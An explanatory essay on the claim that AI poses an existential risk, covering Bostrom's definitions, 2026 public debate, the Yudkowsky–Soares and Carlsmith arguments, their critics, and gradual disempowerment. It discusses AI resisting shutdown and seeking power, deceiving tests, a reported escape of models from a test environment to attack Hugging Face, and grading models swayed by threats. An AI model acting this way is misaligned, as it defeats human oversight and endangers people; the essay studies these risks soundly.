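# The claim that AI could end intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential: the argument and its critics

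## What the claim says and where it comes from

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential, meaning the value that humanity or its successors could still bring about. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Many AI researchers, and several heads of the companies that build AI, believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk. Other researchers and some politicians and activists think the claim is baseless, confused or convenient for the people who make it. Most versions of the claim concern superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. The usual fear is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its makers or users did not intend, and that people could not stop it.

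### The claim in the news

Specialists had argued about this claim for two decades before it reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026. That day Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reproduced his warning that AI's developers think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

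In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the technology journalist Stanciuc (2026) reported that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. Coxon described colleagues who see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

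The post gained force from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. He leads alignment science, the research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hubinger considers the risk from the models of 2026 low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which companies hand AI development over to AI systems and each generation builds the next, perhaps too fast for people to oversee.

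Coxon thought people listened because of the summer's cyberattacks. In July, experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), President Donald Trump posted on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, likened it to warnings about climate change, and declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, then explained that the hoax was the notion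 that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson's version is much narrower, because someone could agree with him about the ten years and still think the danger serious over thirty. By 20 November Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails" for AI, which he said he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a meeting the day before.

The Chinese response was mixed as well. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered the American executives by saying that fear-mongering would only hamper global governance of AI. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, went further and accused leading US firms of using talk of risk to keep competitors out. Yet Chinese regulators had been warning of a similar danger for two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*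 traces the warning to an official safety framework of September 2024, which left open the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who reported Sheehan's judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautioned that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. The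 warning takes up one sentence in a long argument for international cooperation, and two of the essay's three parts deal with the weaknesses of existing governance and ways to improve it.

### Bostrom's definition

Nearly everyone in that quarrel was talking about all humans dying soon. The underlying concept is broader and comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

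Bostrom arrived at this by placing risks on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: a single person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them in a way that radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to.

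| | Personal | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endurable** | A stolen car | A recession in one country | Thinning of the ozone layer |
| **Terminal** | A fatal car crash | Genocide | An existential risk |

A harm can be terminal in Bostrom's sense without being fatal. He counted life imprisonment as terminal for the prisoner and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. The second half of his definition, about permanently curtailed potential, applies the same idea to the species.

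The grid also places many horrific events outside the bottom right-hand cell. A world war fought with conventional weapons counts as endurable, as does a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. (Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable.) Some of what alarmed people in September 2026 would also count as endurable. Amodei's essay, as ABC News reported it, raised the prospect of a swarm of AI agents taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a global disaster but not, by itself, an existential one.

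### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories, and AI turns up in three of them.

In what Bostrom calls a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design. He listed eleven bangs in rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. The failure he had in mind doesn't require a hostile machine, only designers who accidentally give a subgoal top priority. In his example, they tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

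Today's developers train a system on data and see what results, rather than programming its goals line by line. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that people know what data they put into the models but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". The term "misalignment" covers both badly written goals and goals that training produced without anyone choosing them.

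A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from developing into what Bostrom called posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities than ours. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily extracted coal and oil needed to rebuild it, or a stable world government might stop progress. He gave no AI scenario for a crunch and thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

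Shrieks are the category where AI matters most. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's first AI example is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given. If no one had survived, the outcome would have been a bang instead. In his other example, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and the resulting world reflects the group's idiosyncratic values. The AI does exactly what its controllers want, so alignment in the narrow sense has succeeded, but most of the future's potential is still lost.

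The last category is whimpers, in which competition causes a posthuman civilisation to gradually and irrevocably lose the things we value. Uploads, meaning human minds copied into computers, and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve very fast. Those that spent resources on play or anything else unproductive would lose ground to those that did not, and the winners' activities might involve no consciousness. Bostrom called this a "suggestive narrative" and said it was not a rigorous proof. He thought one way to avoid this outcome would be a single highest-level authority able to shape the competition, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

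The man who gave the field its definition also argued, in the same paper, for developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with the other risks, especially nanotechnology.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced the four names with four plainer classes. It defined them in terms of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible.

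- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A misaligned AI that killed everyone in the 2030s would fall in the first class. The small group with its obedient superintelligence would usually fall in the third. Under either list, people could disagree about what counts as a permanent loss. One puzzle is that an AI that outlived humanity would itself seem to be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

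### From 2002 to the Statement on AI Risk

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved AI from fourth on a list of those risks to the centre of the subject, and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ranked it above every other existential risk of the coming century. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement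 mentions only extinction and omits the other half of Bostrom's definition, in which intelligent life survives but its potential is permanently curtailed. In September 2026 public versions of the claim still mostly omitted that half.

### What "risk" means here

Bostrom uses probability in the subjective sense, meaning how likely an outcome is given what people know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test. Some of the physicists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans created, because nobody then had grounds to rule it out. He also counts nuclear war as an existential risk because we cannot rule out that it would exterminate humankind.

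This sets a low bar, since anything not known to be safe counts as a risk. Someone who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity can agree that it "poses an existential risk" as readily as someone who gives it one in two. The claim is therefore not very informative without a probability. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability for all existential risks together below 25%. He added that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention, because so much is at stake.

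The reasoning behind that last remark is expected value. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A 1% chance that all of them die works out at

0.01 × 8,300,000,000 = 83,000,000

expected deaths, in the region of the death toll of the Second World War. A small probability can thus outweigh a near-certain but smaller harm, and the sum above leaves out everyone not yet born. Whether to include them, and whether anyone should let such products steer policy when the probability is little better than a guess, is a matter of long dispute.

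### Three claims in one

The statement that AI poses an existential risk packs together three claims, and people who reject it often reject only one of them.

The first is that the outcome could happen at all. Bostrom assumed this in 2002, when he described a badly programmed machine that destroys humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Much of the present controversy is about that assumption. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried after Coxon's resignation, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, said that an attempt to build a killer virus would more likely fail than work. He said that policy needs a chain of physical evidence, and that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence offer only "handwaving". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,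 objected that a prediction nobody can falsify resembles a religious argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in effect that the details don't matter, since a superintelligence would find methods that humans have not imagined. A low bar for "risk" does not settle this disagreement, but it does mean that Xing and Khlaaf can show that the known routes are very hard and still leave enough probability to count as a risk.

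The second claim is that the damage would be permanent. Someone can believe that AI will cause accidents that kill millions and still deny that any of them would be beyond recovery. In Bostrom's view, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count as existential, and the collapse of civilisation would count only if nobody ever rebuilt it. Permanence is also why he thought ordinary risk management would fail. Societies learned to handle epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but they could not learn this way from a catastrophe that left no survivors, or none free to act on what they had learned.

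The third claim is about value, so no experiment could test it. Almost everybody agrees that the death of every living person would be dreadful. Under the existential claim, it would be worse than the deaths alone because it would also prevent everything that might have come afterwards, and an unending mediocre future could be a disaster of the same order even if nobody died. Bostrom acknowledged that his definition included a value judgement. He wrote that if it were better not to exist, extinction should not count as an existential disaster, and he made the assumption that it is not worse to be alive part of his definition of a "bang".

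## The case that misaligned AI would take control and end humanity

The best-known argument that AI would kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025).

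Carlsmith (2021) made an older, more cautious argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, claiming only a "disturbingly substantive" chance that people will permanently lose control to AI by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and said in November 2025 that he would soon start a job at Anthropic. The two arguments share most of their steps, but an objection can defeat one while barely weakening the other.

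### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, then run a fairly simple algorithm that adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. They describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem*, which sets out the same case, adds that engineers can't simply find and remove the dangerous part, because the planning ability that would make the system dangerous also makes it useful.

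Training also produces systems that pursue goals, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish defends its pieces, changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, and plays at full strength against every opponent, and it doesn't need feelings to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more of this behavior as AI improves, because long tasks involve repeated obstacles and only a system that gets around them will finish. Companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

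But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once went with good nutrition and now leads them to eat ice cream and Doritos. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire strange goals that lead it to give helpful answers in training but behave differently in new circumstances. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means picking the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and thinks the old stories about careless wishes don't apply yet because developers can't make an AI pursue the goal they choose.

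Yudkowsky and Soares think a system with odd goals would not leave people alone, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Suppose an AI has a job that takes ten years, and each year there is a 5% chance that people will switch it off. The chance that it is still running at the end is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Preventing shutdown would make it more likely to finish, whether the job is curing a disease or counting grains of sand. Keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring energy, computers and money would also make it more likely to finish. A system whose goals extended only to its next answer would have much less reason to do any of this.

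To an AI with such reasons, people are an obstacle or a resource. MIRI describes three ways this could end in extinction. The AI could take the sunlight, water and food that people live on. It could get rid of people as potential rivals, since they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it could expand its industry so fast that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, while paying little attention to humans. Some optimists cite Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even a superior agent gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other. Its example is that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

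Could people fight back? MIRI asks its readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans. Such a nation would get through nearly two centuries of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but expects careful planning and simulation to reduce the number of experiments needed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. (How an AI would physically manage it is a dispute of its own.)

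They think all this is hopeless because engineers normally learn from failure, and here nobody would be left to make a second attempt. Testing an AI that is too weak to take over only shows how it behaves when takeover is not an option. MIRI compares this to judging whether a man would abuse power by watching him play a board game. The first real test would come with the first system that could take over.

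MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The MIRI leaders want a worldwide halt until there is a scientific consensus that someone can build superintelligence without destroying humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

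Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly compares AI development to building "a second advanced species", possibly much more powerful than ours. His argument concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and their plans accurately account for what gaining power over people would achieve. He doesn't assume that AI will improve explosively or that a single system will come to dominate.

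He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. All six concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
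| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the multiplication is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ran from about 1% to about 40%.

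The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought that giving an AI perfectly safe motives would be very difficult, but that a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and that heavy penalties for visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than disempowering everyone alive.

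*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies two premises in the table that draw on instrumental convergence, the third (the difficulty of alignment) and the fourth (power-seeking). If power is useful for nearly every goal, then misaligned systems will tend to seek it, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that don't lead to it. Someone who doubted instrumental convergence and halved the probabilities of both premises would cut Carlsmith's total by three quarters, to about 1.3%.

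His headline figure also isn't directly comparable with MIRI's, because MIRI's 90% is conditional on the world continuing to head for superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% includes a large chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. Setting his first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises his estimate to 9.9%. On that basis, the gap between the two estimates is roughly tenfold with his original figures and smaller after his revision.

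### From disempowerment to existential catastrophe

The first five premises don't require anyone to die. People might live on in a world run by other agents, much as chimpanzees do now. Carlsmith uses that comparison to show that humans could be disempowered without a single AI winning, since chimpanzees are disempowered even though no one person or institution rules the world. The sixth premise is a claim about value, that humanity's loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it a 95% probability and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

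Carlsmith follows Toby Ord in counting as an existential catastrophe any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Whether humanity's disempowerment qualifies depends on what the AI systems would do with the future. Carlsmith thinks optimists shouldn't rely on all sufficiently intelligent minds converging on the same goals because those goals are right. If you program an AI to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to discover that it ought to win, or that it ought to relieve poverty. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents converge on cooperation, though he notes that clever, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. He mentions but doesn't pursue the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some of our values.

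His main defence of the premise is that the disempowerment it describes is unintentional. He writes that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. But humanity should choose that path knowingly, rather than have it forced on us by machines we have lost control of.

This is a good reason to avoid the gamble, but it doesn't show that the gamble would turn out badly, because a future that nobody chose could still be good. To justify 95%, Carlsmith also needs the claim that misaligned systems would probably make little of value, and he only briefly sketches an argument for it. He also points out a problem with the definition, which he leaves unresolved. The AI systems in charge could still bring about a wonderful future if they wanted to, so in one sense the potential would survive. Measuring potential by expected value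 avoids this problem, but then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe.

Reducing the probability of the last premise from 95% to 50% lowers the original total from 5.1% to 2.7%, which many people would still find alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares also need a premise about value to extend their conclusion to the whole future, but not to conclude that everyone dies.

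### Analogies and evidence

In a review, Kraus complains that the book relies too much on analogies. To show that alignment is difficult, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch; to nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react; and to computer security, where an adversary looks for every gap. In their online supplement, they acknowledge that some analogies make alignment look easier, then respond by listing ways superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons. Kraus points out that this is another analogy, and that one could counter it by saying that the precursors of nuclear weapons were lethal explosives, whereas those of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

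The analogy with evolution has drawn the most criticism. AI developers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with natural selection. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith adds that evolution could not have made humans care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model learns early on, from human writing, what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so later training can target those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

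Carlsmith also thinks that people who worry about AI often count the evidence in only one direction. They often cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade Kevin Roose to leave his wife in 2023. If Sydney is evidence that alignment is hard, Carlsmith says, then the rarity of similar cases since is evidence that it is easier than some people feared.

Collier, who belongs to the community that takes superintelligent AI seriously as a danger, makes the same point more forcefully in *More Was Possible*. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares cite the fact that AI is grown as a reason to expect alien values, but Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. Collier anticipates the reply that the dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on how anyone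 builds it. That reply would preserve the conclusion, but it would also mean that the chapter on how companies grow AI does very little to support it.

Other reviewers found gaps in particular steps of the argument. Transformer's *Book Review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around. (MIRI would presumably say what it says about horses, that their survival came to depend on how much people happened to care about them.) Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never established that a capable AI must come to want things, but the reposted version disclosed a new result from Anthropic that complicated this objection. Models grading transcripts gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when told that a negative verdict would get the author "punished", and 3% of the time when told that a positive verdict would. *Unfalsifiable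 stories of doom*, a reply by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

The evolution analogy shows that an optimising process can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the process selected for. It doesn't show how often this happens when engineers are watching and correcting. The analogy is enough for Carlsmith's argument, which needs only a substantial chance of misalignment, but well short of what Yudkowsky and Soares need for theirs.

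### Warning shots and the single attempt

A warning shot is a smaller failure that alerts people before a fatal one. Collier argues that the claim about a single attempt makes sense only if there is a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from below human ability to above it at most intellectual work. This idea gets two sentences in the book's introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but AI systems have spent years somewhere in between. He told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She wasn't persuaded, and Kraus also couldn't see why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

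MIRI's defenders say that critics exaggerate the claim. According to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the view is that work on existing systems is "insufficient, not irrelevant". In the same discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work will be insufficient, given that it would include help from much better AI systems and any extra time people manage to gain. His argument is stronger, because judging an effort insufficient requires some idea of how much is needed, and comparisons with space probes don't provide one.

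Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case when they doubt that people would use a warning well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the book, they contrast AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced the probable cause to abraded wiring near a leaky coolant line. When a chatbot misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, and nobody finds out what went wrong inside it. They also expect any disaster to come from a fairly stupid AI, so companies could conclude that the remedy is a smarter one. They note that COVID did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a plausible cause.

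Carlsmith shares some of this pessimism. Training an AI not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect, and more capable systems will be better at predicting what people can detect, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. Some developers would continue anyway. He points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions are still a problem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* likewise concludes that quite plausibly no warning will produce an adequate response. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, though, Carlsmith treats correction as a real possibility. A frightening incident might lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties, and this is part of why his fourth and fifth premises are so far from certain.

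In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Sable, an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, whose makers do no real safety testing and whose attacks everyone blames on human hackers. Kraus thought it implausible that the world would be so inattentive by the time such an AI existed. When OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people noticed that an AI was responsible, and by September Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for slower development. Kraus was right to doubt this inattention, but the companies are still building more powerful systems, so it is too early to say that the warning worked.

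### Multiplying premises

Another objection to Carlsmith's arithmetic is that breaking an argument into steps distorts the answer. Yudkowsky has called one version of this the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a six-step argument no more than 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if every step is practically certain. People may also underrate the later premises because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true.

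Carlsmith raised these problems himself and tried a version with only three premises. It gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%, but the check was weak because he was already so used to the six-step version. He also regarded his product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for this. Rohin Shah put in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

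Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for disaster to happen. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* argues that this may systematically bias estimates downwards, and that it would be better to ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares has made the related point that there may be many separate ways to fail. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that safety needs four things to go right and each has an 80% chance given that the ones before it did. All four go right 41% of the time, so the risk is 59%, although each step has only a 20% chance of failing.

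The bias can run the other way too. Carlsmith worried that his story was "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being concerned about AI. An argument that states few premises may also depend on others it leaves unstated. Yudkowsky and Soares's case has at least five steps, and if all five were necessary, their probabilities would have to average about 98% for the conclusion to reach 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that many paths lead to the same bad outcome. Both ways of estimating the risk are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on whether you expect things to go well or badly by default.

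### Where the two arguments part, and what would refute them

The two camps disagree partly about how good an AI's motives have to be. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith reads the book as an instance of an old worry, that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would optimise the world into something worthless. He largely accepts this for an AI that people trust to run the whole future, but he doesn't think anyone should be building one. He thinks the aim should be systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and that a refusal can be reliable without being humanlike. Image classifiers, he observes, make mistakes that no person would make but are still dependable enough to use.

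Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term target than one with perfect values. They expect developers to miss that target too, because nearly any goal gives a system reasons to resist correction. Carlsmith replies that those reasons are strongest in an AI with long-term goals, and that developers should avoid making that kind of AI. He concedes that an AI with even some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its ethical constraints don't rule out. He calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives "extremely dangerous".

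The camps also disagree about whether AI can help solve the safety problem. Carlsmith hopes that systems of intermediate ability can do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones. This disagreement affects what each side wants done. MacAskill, who puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines many measures, each of which helps a little. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told a MIRI employee that much weaker claims would have supported most of the practical conclusions, and that the book had instead relied on a stronger claim that it failed to justify.

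These disagreements are about what will happen and what causes what, which seems to be typical of the subject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. It found that opposing sides rarely differed over present facts. It also found that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

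MIRI would change its mind if there were a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. It thinks this would require a theory linking how a system behaves in training to how it behaves once it could seize power, and nobody has such a theory. Good behaviour by today's models would not be enough, because if a safe system and a patient, deceptive one would behave identically under test, passing the test makes neither more probable. This reasoning is much weaker for systems that are still bad at deceiving people, however, and MIRI itself describes the first AI systems to try deception as relatively bad at it, so their good behaviour should count as some evidence of safety. A superintelligence built with present methods that left people alive and in control would refute MIRI's argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence this way would kill everyone.

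Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right. He wrote that he would be much less worried if any of his premises turned out to be false. One would be false if collections of specialised tools, with no plans of their own, came to do most of the valuable work. Another would be false if ordinary testing caught nearly all dangerous systems before release. By 2025 he also thought that humanity's position would be substantially better if AI systems able to transform research followed instructions as safely as the models of that time did.

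## The case that humanity could lose its future without dying out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to take over and kill everyone. Other writers think the likelier danger lies in the second half of Bostrom's definition, where people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. Their main worry is disempowerment, humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, and some of them think it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the baseline scenario, the one to expect if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. (He also doubts that humans would survive it for long.)

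*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. A rich and populous world could meet both conditions. Dependence alone can't be enough, since people already depend on many machines they don't understand. For example, a country that lets an AI assess everyone's taxes doesn't meet the second condition if it could return the job to human officials next year.

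### Why the economy and culture serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a slow loss of control. It starts by asking why economies, cultures and governments give people any of what they want. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that these systems have always needed people in order to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no modern economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

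In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply, workers may have no other tasks to move to. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to rivals that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers even more reliant on AI. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend, and businesses would cater to whoever still had money.

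Humanity could be disempowered in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now, but they would make a shrinking share of decisions, and most economic activity might go into computing projects that don't benefit them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get food and shelter, perhaps because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy, though entertainment might still be almost free.

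Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Harmful ideologies have often done well, but an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, selected and consumed most of the world's content, an idea could spread among machines however much it harmed humans.

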